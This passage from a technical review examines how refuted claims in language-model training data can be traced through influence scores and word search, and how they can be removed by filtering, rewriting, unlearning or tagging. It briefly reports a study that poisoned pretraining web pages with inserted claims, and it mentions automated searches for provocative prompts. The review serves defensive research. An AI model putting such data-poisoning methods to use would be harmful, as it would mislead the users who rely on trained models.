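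The middle term is the inverse of the *Hessian*, H, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, the rest of the training data constrains the weights in that direction, and removing one document would hardly move them. A single document can matter a lot in directions where the loss curves only slightly, because few other documents constrain the weights there. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this difference by shrinking a document's estimated effect in the sharply curved directions and magnifying it in the flatter ones.

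Suppose a model has two weights and was trained on 100 documents (all numbers here are invented). Many of the documents depend on the first weight, which has a curvature of 4, and few depend on the second, which has a curvature of 0.5. The query gradient for the false answer about the cheetah is (2, 1).

| Document | Gradient | Plain product | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General article about cheetahs | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
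| News story about the skull | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Article exposing the fake | (1, −1) | 1 | −1.5 |

The news story scores (2 × 0)/4 + (1 × 1)/0.5 = 2. Dividing by the number of documents gives an estimate that removing the story would raise the loss on the false answer by 0.02, making that answer about 2 per cent less likely. The exposure has a negative score, so removing it would make the false answer slightly more likely, even though the plain product gave both documents the same score.

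A real model has billions of weights, and the number of entries in its Hessian is the square of that, so every practical method replaces the Hessian with something simpler. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely has. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual fixes for this problem change what the score measures, and that retraining a model is partly random.

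Asking the counterfactual question about one document at a time can also mislead. If a hundred pages repeat a rumour, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though the model learned the rumour from them collectively. This is a serious limitation for refuted claims, since the most harmful ones tend to appear on many pages.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

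A much simpler approach is to search the training text for the words in the question and answer. *BM25*, a standard search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It can find documents that state an answer, but because it doesn't use the model, it can't identify which ones the model learned the answer from.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two approaches on a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages in its pretraining data, about 160 billion tokens. Their influence method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient and scales it to the same length, so that long passages don't rank highly just because their gradients are large. They used it to search for the passages behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where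 Carleton College is located.

BM25, which matches words, was better than TrackStar, a gradient method, at finding passages that state the fact. It put at least one such passage in its top ten for 84.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 points and BM25's by only 0.83. Gradient methods estimate roughly the effect of one such step, so this second test may favour them. Even so, passages chosen by the plain product of gradients raised the probability by only 0.04 points.

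Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved were only loosely related to the fact. The top passage for the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was a biography of a different Alemayehu. The model's answers seem to have been based partly on names and on how often certain answers occur. Passages that stated the fact became more prominent in the rankings as models grew and trained for longer.

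Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. TrackStar found a passage supporting the answer for 28.5 per cent of them, but many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer. A model may therefore give a false answer that no training document asserts. It could call the Gansu skull the earliest cheetah because it vaguely associates old fossils with China.

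In a smaller experiment, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, did remove documents and retrain. They finetuned a 300-million-weight model on about 1.6 million short examples from Wikipedia and picked 50 facts that it had learned from them. They then removed all 11,522 examples marked in the data set as stating one of those facts, and finetuned the original model again. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by only 9 points, compared with 46 points when they removed the same number of examples chosen by their best influence method.

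Some of that larger drop came from damage to a more general skill. Accuracy on other facts of the same types also fell by about 14 points, so the method had probably selected examples that taught the model how to answer those types of question. The marks showing which examples stated a fact came from an automatically built data set, so some of those examples may have escaped removal. Even so, deleting every page that asserts a refuted claim might do little to stop a model from repeating it.

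### Evidence in a few tokens

Earlier comparisons of word matching and influence methods gave conflicting results, partly because each used different data, questions and training. For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one property of the training data at a time. They finetuned Qwen3.5 4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it.

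One set of facts was about made-up functions that always return the same value. A language model wrote documents of about 140 words on each function, in seven styles such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The test question used the phrase "The output of … is", which the researchers had banned from these documents. The other set was rules for sorting objects at a depot. Under one rule, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and any other suitcase goes to Cedar, whatever its other properties. The test asked about a "valise" with a new combination of properties, and the word "valise" never appeared in training.

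The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In some versions they added *distractors*, single lines that copied the wording of the test question and ended in the right answer but were about a different function. They scored each method by *recall*. For a fact with ten documents, recall was the share of those ten that appeared in the method's top ten.

Recall fell as the number of documents per function rose. With one document, a method called TRAK found it 88 per cent of the time, but with 50 it found only 7 per cent of them. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. The amount of repetition also differed. Training lasted about 1,000 steps in every case, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one, but only four times when there were 50.

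The scores of individual tokens suggested that the standard score was failing because it averages over all the tokens in a document, when only a few carried the evidence. One document about the depot stated the rule in question but ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, and its highest-scoring tokens were names of objects.

The ordinary training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, then

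∇L = (1 − p) ∇L*, where L* = −log [p / (1 − p)]

L* is the negative log-odds of the token. Once the model has learned the rule, it may predict "Birch" with a probability of 0.99, while the name of an object might get 0.5. The ordinary loss multiplies the gradient of L* by one minus the token's probability, which is 0.01 for "Birch" and 0.5 for the name, so the name counts fifty times as much. The tokens that express a fact can therefore nearly disappear from the score because the model has learned the fact.

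Yu and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient with the gradient of L* and scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. These are the average recall figures before and after both changes.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Depot rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 7% → 100% | 0% → 99% | 4% → 31% |
| EK-FAC | 59% → 100% | 6% → 100% | 19% → 55% |
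| TrackStar | 14% → 96% | 3% → 13% | 7% → 32% |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 points. In the Wikipedia experiment, changing the loss also helped every method, but keeping only the top tokens made little difference. Evidence is probably more concentrated in a few tokens in some texts than in others, which also matters for filtering tokens out of training data.

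BM25 did well because the functions and depot rules had distinctive words. It also needed only seconds on 5,000 short documents, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler scores took about 39 hours on one GPU. The benchmark is artificial in other ways too. Every answer is a single token, and the finetuning damaged the models badly. On a test of general knowledge, the original model scored 49.5 per cent, while the three finetuned models that the researchers tested scored between 20 and 34.

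Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For answers that only the model trained on all the text got right, they checked whether influence methods retrieved the removed sentences.

The results were good for some grammatical patterns but poor for facts. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences had the same pattern. For facts, at most 35 per cent mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of one method's top sentences mentioned only one part.

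Removing the sentences had also made little difference to accuracy on most facts. Among facts with at least ten supporting sentences in Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The drop may be small partly because the test was multiple-choice. A model trained without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, could stop wrongly picking Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and pick Prague instead. Each model was trained only once, so a small part of the difference could be chance.

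### Documents that look alike

To trace a refuted claim, a method has to distinguish documents that share a subject but treat it in opposite ways. *DATE-LM*, a set of tests by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), includes a similar task. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and used attribution methods to find them. In a harder version, they added conversations in which the user makes the same kind of harmful request but the assistant refuses.

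Attribution methods then ranked many of the refusals as unsafe. With one small model, the score of LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.70 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The score of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to similarities in style even when the intent differs. Refutations might be even harder for these methods, because a refusal normally leaves out the harmful information, while a debunking article repeats the claim.

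In the same tests, word matching did worse than LESS when the supporting documents shared fewer words with the questions. Jiao and colleagues reduced the overlap by replacing names in the documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. With a one-billion-weight model, BM25 ranked 31 per cent of the supporting documents in its top 50, and LESS ranked 50 per cent. A word search can find nearly every page that uses the rare name *Acinonyx kurteni*, but someone tracing a vague health myth would have no such name to search for.

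In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked the models questions about the articles. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed for the answers. A ranking model trained on pairs of articles and anti-documents put a correct source in its top ten 52.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for the best ordinary search method. When the questions were indirect, the figures were 17.7 and 12.0 per cent.

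An anti-document keeps the subject but drops the claim, while a refutation keeps the claim and adds a verdict. A method trained to reject anti-documents therefore wouldn't learn to distinguish an article debunking a rumour from a page endorsing it. Li and colleagues also warn that a document's high rank is evidence that it supports an answer but doesn't establish that it caused the answer.

Software that looks for the sources of sentences in a summary makes a related mistake when it links a sentence to a source that refutes it. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), a method based on similarity of meaning did this for 10 per cent of sentences. A method that checked whether the source implied the sentence did it for 0 per cent when it could choose one source sentence, and 7 per cent when it could choose three. This kind of check could sort the results of a word search into pages that support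 a claim and pages that reject it, but it would not show what the model learned from either.

### What a high score means for a refutation

None of these benchmarks contains documents that state a claim and then reject it, so what follows is an inference from how the scores work. A debunking article about the cheetah contains the same key words as the news story (the species name, "earliest" and "cheetah"). If a few such tokens account for most of the score, the two documents could score about equally as sources of the false answer. A high score would then be no evidence that the document endorsed the claim.

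It would not necessarily be a mistake, either. When a verdict v comes before the content c, the loss is the sum of a term for each, so the influence score also has two parts:

I = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(v) − ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(c | v)

If the model has learned to connect the claim with its verdict, making the claim more likely after the word "false" does little to make it more likely elsewhere, and the second part is close to zero. If the verdict was lost in training, the second part may be as large as for a page that endorses the claim. The high score would then be correct, because the debunking article did make the model more likely to repeat the rumour.

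Splitting the score into two parts doesn't fully separate the effects of the claim and the verdict. As Yu and colleagues note, a token's score also depends on the text before it, so the score for "cheetah" reflects whether the word "false" came first. Subtracting the verdict tokens' scores from the total is therefore not the same as training on the document without those tokens.

Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens worked very well on the benchmark, but it could make this problem worse. In a good refutation, the sentence that repeats the claim may have high positive scores, while the explanation that the skull was a composite may have negative ones. The average of the top ten would then leave out the explanation, which is the part that counteracted the claim.

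The sign of a document's influence score also matters, because an auditor who ignores it can rank a refutation that strongly discouraged the false answer among that answer's top causes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) distinguishes between ranking documents by the size of their influence and ranking them by whether they helped or harmed the prediction. It also compares 12 methods and finds little agreement between those based on gradients, internal states and shared words, so the list of causes may depend heavily on the method.

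Sindlinger and colleagues used a contrast that might help. They scored a document's influence on a correct sentence and subtracted its influence on an almost identical incorrect one. For a refuted claim, an auditor could compare two answers:

ΔI(d) = I(d, "the skull is genuine") − I(d, "the skull is a fake")

An article about the skull may make both answers more likely just by mentioning it, and the subtraction would cancel much of that shared effect. A positive result would mean that the document favoured the false answer on balance. But for the facts in their own study, the subtraction gave much the same rankings as the ordinary score.

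### A test that separates claim from verdict

Researchers could use retraining to settle what they can't settle from a score. The experiment with two copies of a small model already compares refuted claims with and without their verdicts. Researchers would add a third version of the training text, replacing the claim and everything said about it with neutral text of the same length. They would train a model on each version and measure how often it affirmed the claim. The percentages below are invented to show the possible results.

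| Verdict removed | Both kept | Claim removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 59 | 20 | The model learned the claim and the verdict made almost no difference |
| 60 | 21 | 20 | The verdict cancelled the effect of the claim |
| 60 | 5 | 20 | The refutation also corrected a belief the model would have had anyway |
| 60 | 60 | 59 | The false answer came from other documents or from guessing |

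Most real results would probably fall between the first two rows. If V, B and C are the three percentages from left to right, the share of the claim's effect that the verdict prevented is

(V − B) / (V − C)

Suppose a model gives the false answer 60% of the time when trained on documents that state the claim without the verdict, 50% when the verdict is included, and 20% when the documents are removed. Without the verdict, the documents add 40 percentage points, and including it prevents 10 of them, or a quarter of the increase. Slocum and colleagues compared finetuning on claims with and without disclaimers and found little difference when the claims were plausible.

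Three training runs would be enough to test hundreds of claims. The researchers could divide the claims into three groups and rotate the versions, so that each claim appeared in a different version in each run. Every model would then train on the same number of verdicts and have the same chance to learn what verdicts mean. More runs would still help to check whether differences between versions were due to chance. When Yu and colleagues retrained their model on unchanged data, it correctly answered questions on only about 86 per cent of the 50 facts it had previously got right.

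The claims would have to be invented, or so obscure that the researchers could find every document about them. With famous claims, the result could easily look like the last row of the table, since models can often get facts right without training on the sentences that state them. The researchers should also ask each model directly about the refutation, to detect verdicts lost at recall.

A test like this is practical for small models. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their reported experiments would take about 730 GPU hours. But if a small model ignored verdicts, that would be little evidence that larger ones do too, because the effect of tags on learning only became noticeable at about one billion weights.

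Researchers could also use the results to check the attribution methods. For each refutation, the difference between "both kept" and "claim removed" is its real effect on the false answer, and a good influence score should predict it. If a method gave high scores to refutations that had no real effect, it would mostly be matching words. A method whose scores followed the measured effects would be worth trying on larger models, which are too expensive to retrain for every question.

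## Removing, rewriting or unlearning refuted material

A developer who has found the pages that contain a refuted claim can delete them before training, rewrite them to state what is true, or leave them in and try to make the trained model forget the claim. Researchers have tried all three, though mostly on material other than refuted claims.

### Deleting a whole subject

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because small models know too little about those subjects to test the method on them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

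One study compared two kinds of filter. The first dropped every document that a classifier judged to be medical. The second left individual medical tokens out of the training loss, and in one version also replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more of the models' knowledge of biology, because it can remove a few words from a page on hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella and keep the rest.

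Both filters worked better in larger models. When medical tokens were replaced, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were dropped. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and the filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

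The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. When the researchers flipped some of its labels at random, even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing anything that might be medical. This also deleted a lot of harmless text and made the models somewhat worse in general, but large models could learn most other subjects from the remaining text.

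### Deleting a claim

False claims are harder to filter out than a subject because they use the same words as true ones. The word "catheter" suggests a medical text, but nothing in the sentence "*Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah" suggests that it is false.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that existing tools for screening training text flagged 76 to 99 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice but did not respond to false facts. A detector based on a model's activations scored false data higher than matched true data on features linked to hallucination. But a developer sorting web pages doesn't have a matched true version of each page to compare it with.

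Another option is to ask a language model to find the errors. The instructions in *AutoData* (2026) tell a Gemini model to list only errors it is confident about, and to skip statements that were once true unless they are clearly wrong today. These rules should help avoid false alarms, but a model that has learned a refuted claim as true won't flag it. The method should therefore work best on well-known errors, where models already tend to be right.

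The developer therefore needs an outside list of refuted material. Good lists exist for retracted papers. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, had flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in Gracia's random sample. Such a list includes the retracted papers but not the news stories and later studies that repeat their findings. Even a complete list might not be enough, because Yu and colleagues found that removing the examples marked as stating a fact may barely affect a model's accuracy on that fact.

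A developer could apply token filtering to refuted claims by deleting the sentences that assert a claim and keeping the rest of the page. But deliberately deleting too much probably wouldn't work here. A model that loses half of its text on history can learn history from the other half, but if a filter removes everything that mentions the Gansu skull, there may be no text left that explains what the skull really was.

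### What goes missing with the refutations

A filter that searches for the claim will also remove Deng's article exposing the fake. The model would then have no evidence against the claim if a user or a web page mentioned it.

A careless filter could make matters worse, because refutations are easier to spot than endorsements. As an invented example, suppose that 100 pages endorse a rumour and 10 refute it. A filter that searches for words like "hoax" and "debunked" might remove nine of the refutations but only half of the endorsements. The model would then train on 50 endorsements for every refutation, up from 10.

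Some evidence suggests that deletion can also make models worse at recognising bad material. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text. They then gave the models safety training, finetuned them on school maths, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
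|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained on only the safest text failed to learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them.

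Rathi and Radford found the opposite. After the same training in refusing medical questions, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered other questions normally. The model trained without medical documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Harmful text is different because its words are familiar from harmless contexts. The filtered models were also worse at distinguishing one medical field from another.

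By this reasoning, refuted claims are more like harmful text than medical knowledge, because a health myth combines familiar words into a false claim. Deleting the myths would therefore probably make a model worse at recognising them, although neither study tested this.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes adding falsehoods, each with a label and a correction, as 5 to 10 per cent of the finetuning data. The results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that the labels alone would do little to stop a model from believing plausible claims, so most of any benefit would have to come from the corrections.

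Token filtering may offer a compromise. When a page states a claim and then gives the verdict, a developer could exclude only the claim's tokens from the training loss. The model would then learn to follow the claim with its rebuttal, but training would no longer reward it for producing the claim. This is a conjecture, and it works only when the claim comes first. If the warning comes first, the model is left training on the words "the following claim is false". A long rebuttal also tends to repeat the claim, so the filter would have to find every repetition.

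### Restating the text

Rewriting can keep the information in a refutation without asserting the claim. An article about the cheetah skull might describe the find for a page and mention the retraction in a note at the bottom. A rewritten version could begin: "In 2008 two palaeontologists described a skull from Gansu as a new species of cheetah. The skull was a composite, and one of the palaeontologists retracted the paper in 2012."

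Maini and colleagues required their rewriting model to make each sentence safe when read in isolation. For refuted claims, a suitable equivalent would be that each sentence must be true on its own. A model trained on the rewritten text would then not have to connect a claim with a warning elsewhere on the page, because no sentence would need one.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports the closest test of this idea. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. The posts made up less than 2 per cent of the training tokens. The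 researchers then asked each model 12 questions about the fires, most of which didn't mention arson, and repeated the experiment across three training runs.

| Training text | Answers reporting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Rewriting the posts mostly removed the false story, but the models still gave the wrong number of charges, often 14. The neutral models rarely gave a wrong number, presumably because they seldom mentioned charges.

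A second experiment by Tian and Rizoiu shows that a rewriter has to change the wording about arrests, because correcting only the number would have left the false story almost intact. They wrote passages that combined either number, 24 or 183, with either "arrests for arson" or the correct wording about charges. Passages about arrests led the models to report arrests in 58 per cent of answers when the number was right and 67 per cent when it was wrong. Passages about charges never did.

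The experiment covers a single story, and across the three runs on false posts, the number of answers that reported arrests ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12. It also didn't test false posts with a correction underneath. It therefore shows that restated text is better than uncorrected text, but the claim that restating works better than a distant warning is still a conjecture.

Developers already rewrite web text on a large scale to improve its quality. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B identify each page's purpose and then write a better version. Adding the best of these versions to good web text raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0 points for a model with one billion weights and 2.5 points for one with seven billion. The smaller model scored lower when trained on rewritten text alone than on good web text alone (27.0 against 28.9). The mixture sometimes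 contains both the original and the rewritten version of a page. If the original contained a refuted claim, the developer would have to leave it out, or the model would still train on the claim.

Ordinary rewriting isn't meant to remove false claims. The checklist in *DataOrchestra* (2026) requires all substantive content to survive. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers inserted claims into web pages and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. The claims survived in 65.3 per cent of the pages.

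That test followed a common method that splits a page into passages of at most 225 words and rewrites each separately. A retraction notice at the end of a paper would be in a different passage from the findings, so the rewriting model would polish the findings without the notice in its input. It might also remove signs of unreliability, such as clumsy writing.

The rewriting model therefore needs the whole page and any notice or fact-check published elsewhere. It can't be relied on to produce the verdict without them, since the models that Thelwall tested missed most retractions. It may also add mistakes. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) found factual errors in 15 per cent of machine-written documents from a smaller version of its method and 9 per cent from a larger one, both higher than the rate in real documents. That method writes new documents instead of restating old ones,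 so rewriting from a source should introduce fewer errors.

Rewriting retracted papers would take a modest amount of computing. If the roughly 12,200 that Gracia found in peS2o average 7,000 tokens each, rewriting them all would produce about 85 million tokens, compared with the over 100 billion that Maini and colleagues produced. Collecting and checking the verdicts would be harder, especially for rumours that nobody has catalogued.

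### Making a finished model forget

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge. Of the three remedies, only this one can help when the verdict comes after training. Paul and colleagues tested it on the 141 claims from retracted papers and nearly 300 other claims from computer science and medicine.

For each claim, GPT-5 wrote eight questions in four formats, such as multiple choice and true or false. The researchers kept the questions that an OLMo 3 model could answer and split them into two sets that covered the same claims in different words. They ran the unlearning on one set and tested the model on both. If the model had lost the claim, it should have failed on both. They also tested it on knowledge it was supposed to keep, including findings from papers that the retracted ones cited.

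The simplest method, *gradient difference*, trains the model to lower

J = log p(a | q) − λ log p(a′ | q′)

where a is the answer to a question q about an unwanted claim, and a′ is the answer to a question q′ that the model should still get right. Lowering J makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely, and λ sets the balance between them. A second method, *negative preference optimisation*, pushes less hard once an answer has become much less likely than it was in the original model. The version below also includes the term that protects other knowledge. These are the percentages of correct answers for the retracted papers after unlearning on the first set.

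| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Reworded questions | Findings of cited papers | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, original | 88 | 85 | 87 | 59 |
| Gradient difference | 45 | 78 | 86 | 59 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 63 | 75 | 69 | 55 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 85 | 76 | 84 | 65 |
| Gradient difference | 68 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 33 | 13 | 66 | 51 |

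Gradient difference did little damage, but it also hardly changed the answers to the reworded questions. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying claim in place.

The last row doesn't fit that conclusion, because Llama did even worse on the reworded questions than on those used for unlearning. It also lost 14 points on the general knowledge test and 18 on the cited papers. A score of 13 per cent is probably worse than guessing, since many of the questions offered only two options. The model may have learned to choose wrong answers, or stopped answering in the expected form, rather than forgotten the material. In examples from the computer science papers, models did choose wrong answers, confidently answering "false" to statements that the papers support.

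Unlearning worked better for claims with more reworded questions, much as Berglund and colleagues' chatbots needed many paraphrases of a description before they could use it. The effect also extended beyond the fixed formats, as OLMo's average loss on the unwanted answers to 50 open questions about computer science rose from 1.39 to 2.59. Training on many more wordings might therefore remove a claim more thoroughly, though perhaps with more side damage.

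When a claim is widely repeated, it is also hard to find enough of the bad material. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that methods for undoing the effects of corrupted data get worse quickly when developers have identified less than 80 per cent of it. Tracing wrong answers back to training documents could help with the search, but those documents may be true. One method in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) traces wrong answers to correct training examples that the model supposedly used by mistake, and suppresses those examples. For the cheetah claim, this method might suppress sound articles about old fossils from China.

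Another option is to train the model further on the truth, but this can fail in a way that direct questions don't reveal. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. Afterwards it preferred the right capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons. They also had it play a game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the right capital 11 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88 per cent for a model trained on true capitals throughout.

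In this extreme case, false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers instead added false statements alongside true ones, the corrected model still won 83 per cent of games. Most refuted claims on the web are closer to the milder case, but the extreme case is a good reason to test a repaired model on tasks that use the fact as well as on questions about it.

Unlearning can also wear off with later training. Rathi and Radford finetuned their models on medical text to see how quickly the knowledge returned. At the largest model size, a model that had never seen medical tokens needed 13 times as much text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had learned medicine and then unlearned it. A refuted claim could return in the same way if it appears again in new training data.

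Even perfect unlearning would not teach the model that a claim had been refuted. A model that had forgotten the cheetah claim could not warn a user who had just read about it, and would have to judge it like any other claim about an unfamiliar fossil.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | When it acts | What the developer needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | Before training | Which documents assert the claim | Copies and retellings slip through, and refutations and other useful text disappear |
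| Deleting tokens | Before or during training | Which words on each page assert the claim | Labelling errors weaken it quickly, and false claims have no vocabulary of their own |
| Rewriting | Before training | The claim, the verdict and preferably what is true instead | The rewriter misses the verdict, corrects only a detail or adds a new error |
| Unlearning | After training | The claim in many wordings, and what the model must not lose | The claim survives in other wordings, or other knowledge goes with it |

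The right choice depends on the document. Deleting an old copy of a retracted paper loses little if the collection also has a copy with the retraction notice. A page that states a claim and corrects it much further down is worth rewriting, because it contains both the verdict and the explanation. A good fact-check that spends most of its length on what happened may need no treatment. Unlearning makes most sense as a stopgap for a model already in use, until the developer can train a new one on better text.

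## Keeping source and verdict attached to the text

A developer can also leave refuted text unchanged and train the model on it with a label giving its verdict or source. After training, the developer can use these labels, for instance by asking the model only for the kind of text labeled as good.

### Good and bad tags

*Conditional training* means training with a tag before each text so that the model ties what it learns to the tag. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), training small models with 124 million weights from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, roughly the chance that a reader would find it rude or disrespectful. The researchers put a "good" tag before low-scoring sentences and a "bad" tag before the rest. To generate text after training, they prompted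 the model with the good tag.

The average toxicity of the generated text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tags also made the models less likely to produce personal information, such as email addresses, or Python code that broke the language's style guide. Removing documents with poor scores also worked well, but in the personal information and Python experiments it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method the team tried.

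An invented example shows why starting with the good tag helps. Suppose that 100 pages discuss the earliest cheetah. Of the 40 unreliable pages, 36 name the Gansu skull, while only three of the 60 reliable pages do. A model that fits the pages perfectly without tags names the skull 39 per cent of the time. If every page is tagged correctly, the model names the skull after a good tag only 5 per cent of the time (three in 60). But if the classifier mistakes half of the unreliable pages for good ones, 21 of the 80 pages tagged good name the skull, so the rate rises to 26 per cent.

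Such mistakes are much more likely with false claims than with insults, because a classifier can usually recognise an insult from its wording. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the undesirable things models learn from the web, but none of their three experiments covered falsehoods.

Even correct tags may not stop a model from treating a specific refuted claim as true. Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on documents that each carried a disclaimer, and the models still internalised plausible claims. Calling the disclaimer a "bad" tag would probably not have changed that. Putting a good tag before the question doesn't help either if no text with a good tag mentions the claim. Most web text is polite, so the training data has many examples of a good tag followed by text without insults, but it may have none of a good tag followed by a denial that the Gansu skull came from a cheetah.

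Tags worked best when used from the start of training. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half. Tags gave limited protection against deliberate attacks, since a second model that searched for provocative prompts was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds. Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, got good results against toxicity by tagging only a fraction of the pretraining text. That is encouraging for refuted claims, because most web pages have no verdict to attach and a method that needed a tag on every page would be of little use.

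### A token that warns of unsafe text

Maini and colleagues trained their model to predict a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". They inserted it at random positions in text that their classifiers had judged unsafe, until it made up 5 per cent of the length, and never put it in safe text. The model therefore learned to assign the token a higher probability when the preceding text looked harmful.

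They then used this probability to choose what the model writes. Their method keeps several candidate continuations of the answer. At each step, it computes the probability of the warning token coming next after each candidate, discards the half with the highest values, and keeps the most likely of the remaining candidates. Suppose the model is naming the place where the earliest cheetah lived, and "China" is the most probable of four candidates. If the warning token has a probability of 0.4 after "China" and less than 0.05 after the others, the method drops "China" and one other candidate, then chooses between the remaining two.

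When a verdict follows its content, the loss includes the term −log p(v | c), so the model learns how likely the verdict is given the content. This method checks that probability before adding each token, which ordinary text generation does not do.

The success rate of harmful requests fell from 20.0 to about 8 per cent when the researchers added the warning token to the rewritten text, refusals and lessons about harm. When they introduced the token only during finetuning, the rate was about 30 per cent. But that model seems to have been pretrained on ordinary text, so part of the gap may come from the rewritten material rather than the timing of the token.

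The researchers did not use the token on false claims, and two features of the method could cause trouble there. The method looks only one token ahead, so it might discard the opening of a correct answer such as "In 2008, two researchers described a skull from China, but it was a fake". It also drops half of the candidates at every step, even when none is harmful.

### Web addresses and quality scores

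Developers usually know a page's web address even when nobody has judged its content. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document and left it out of the training loss. They dropped the names for the last 10 per cent of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests, the same as a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. Without the final stage, the average was 50.3 per cent when the prompt didn't include a website name.

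Including a web address in the prompt also changed the model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site.

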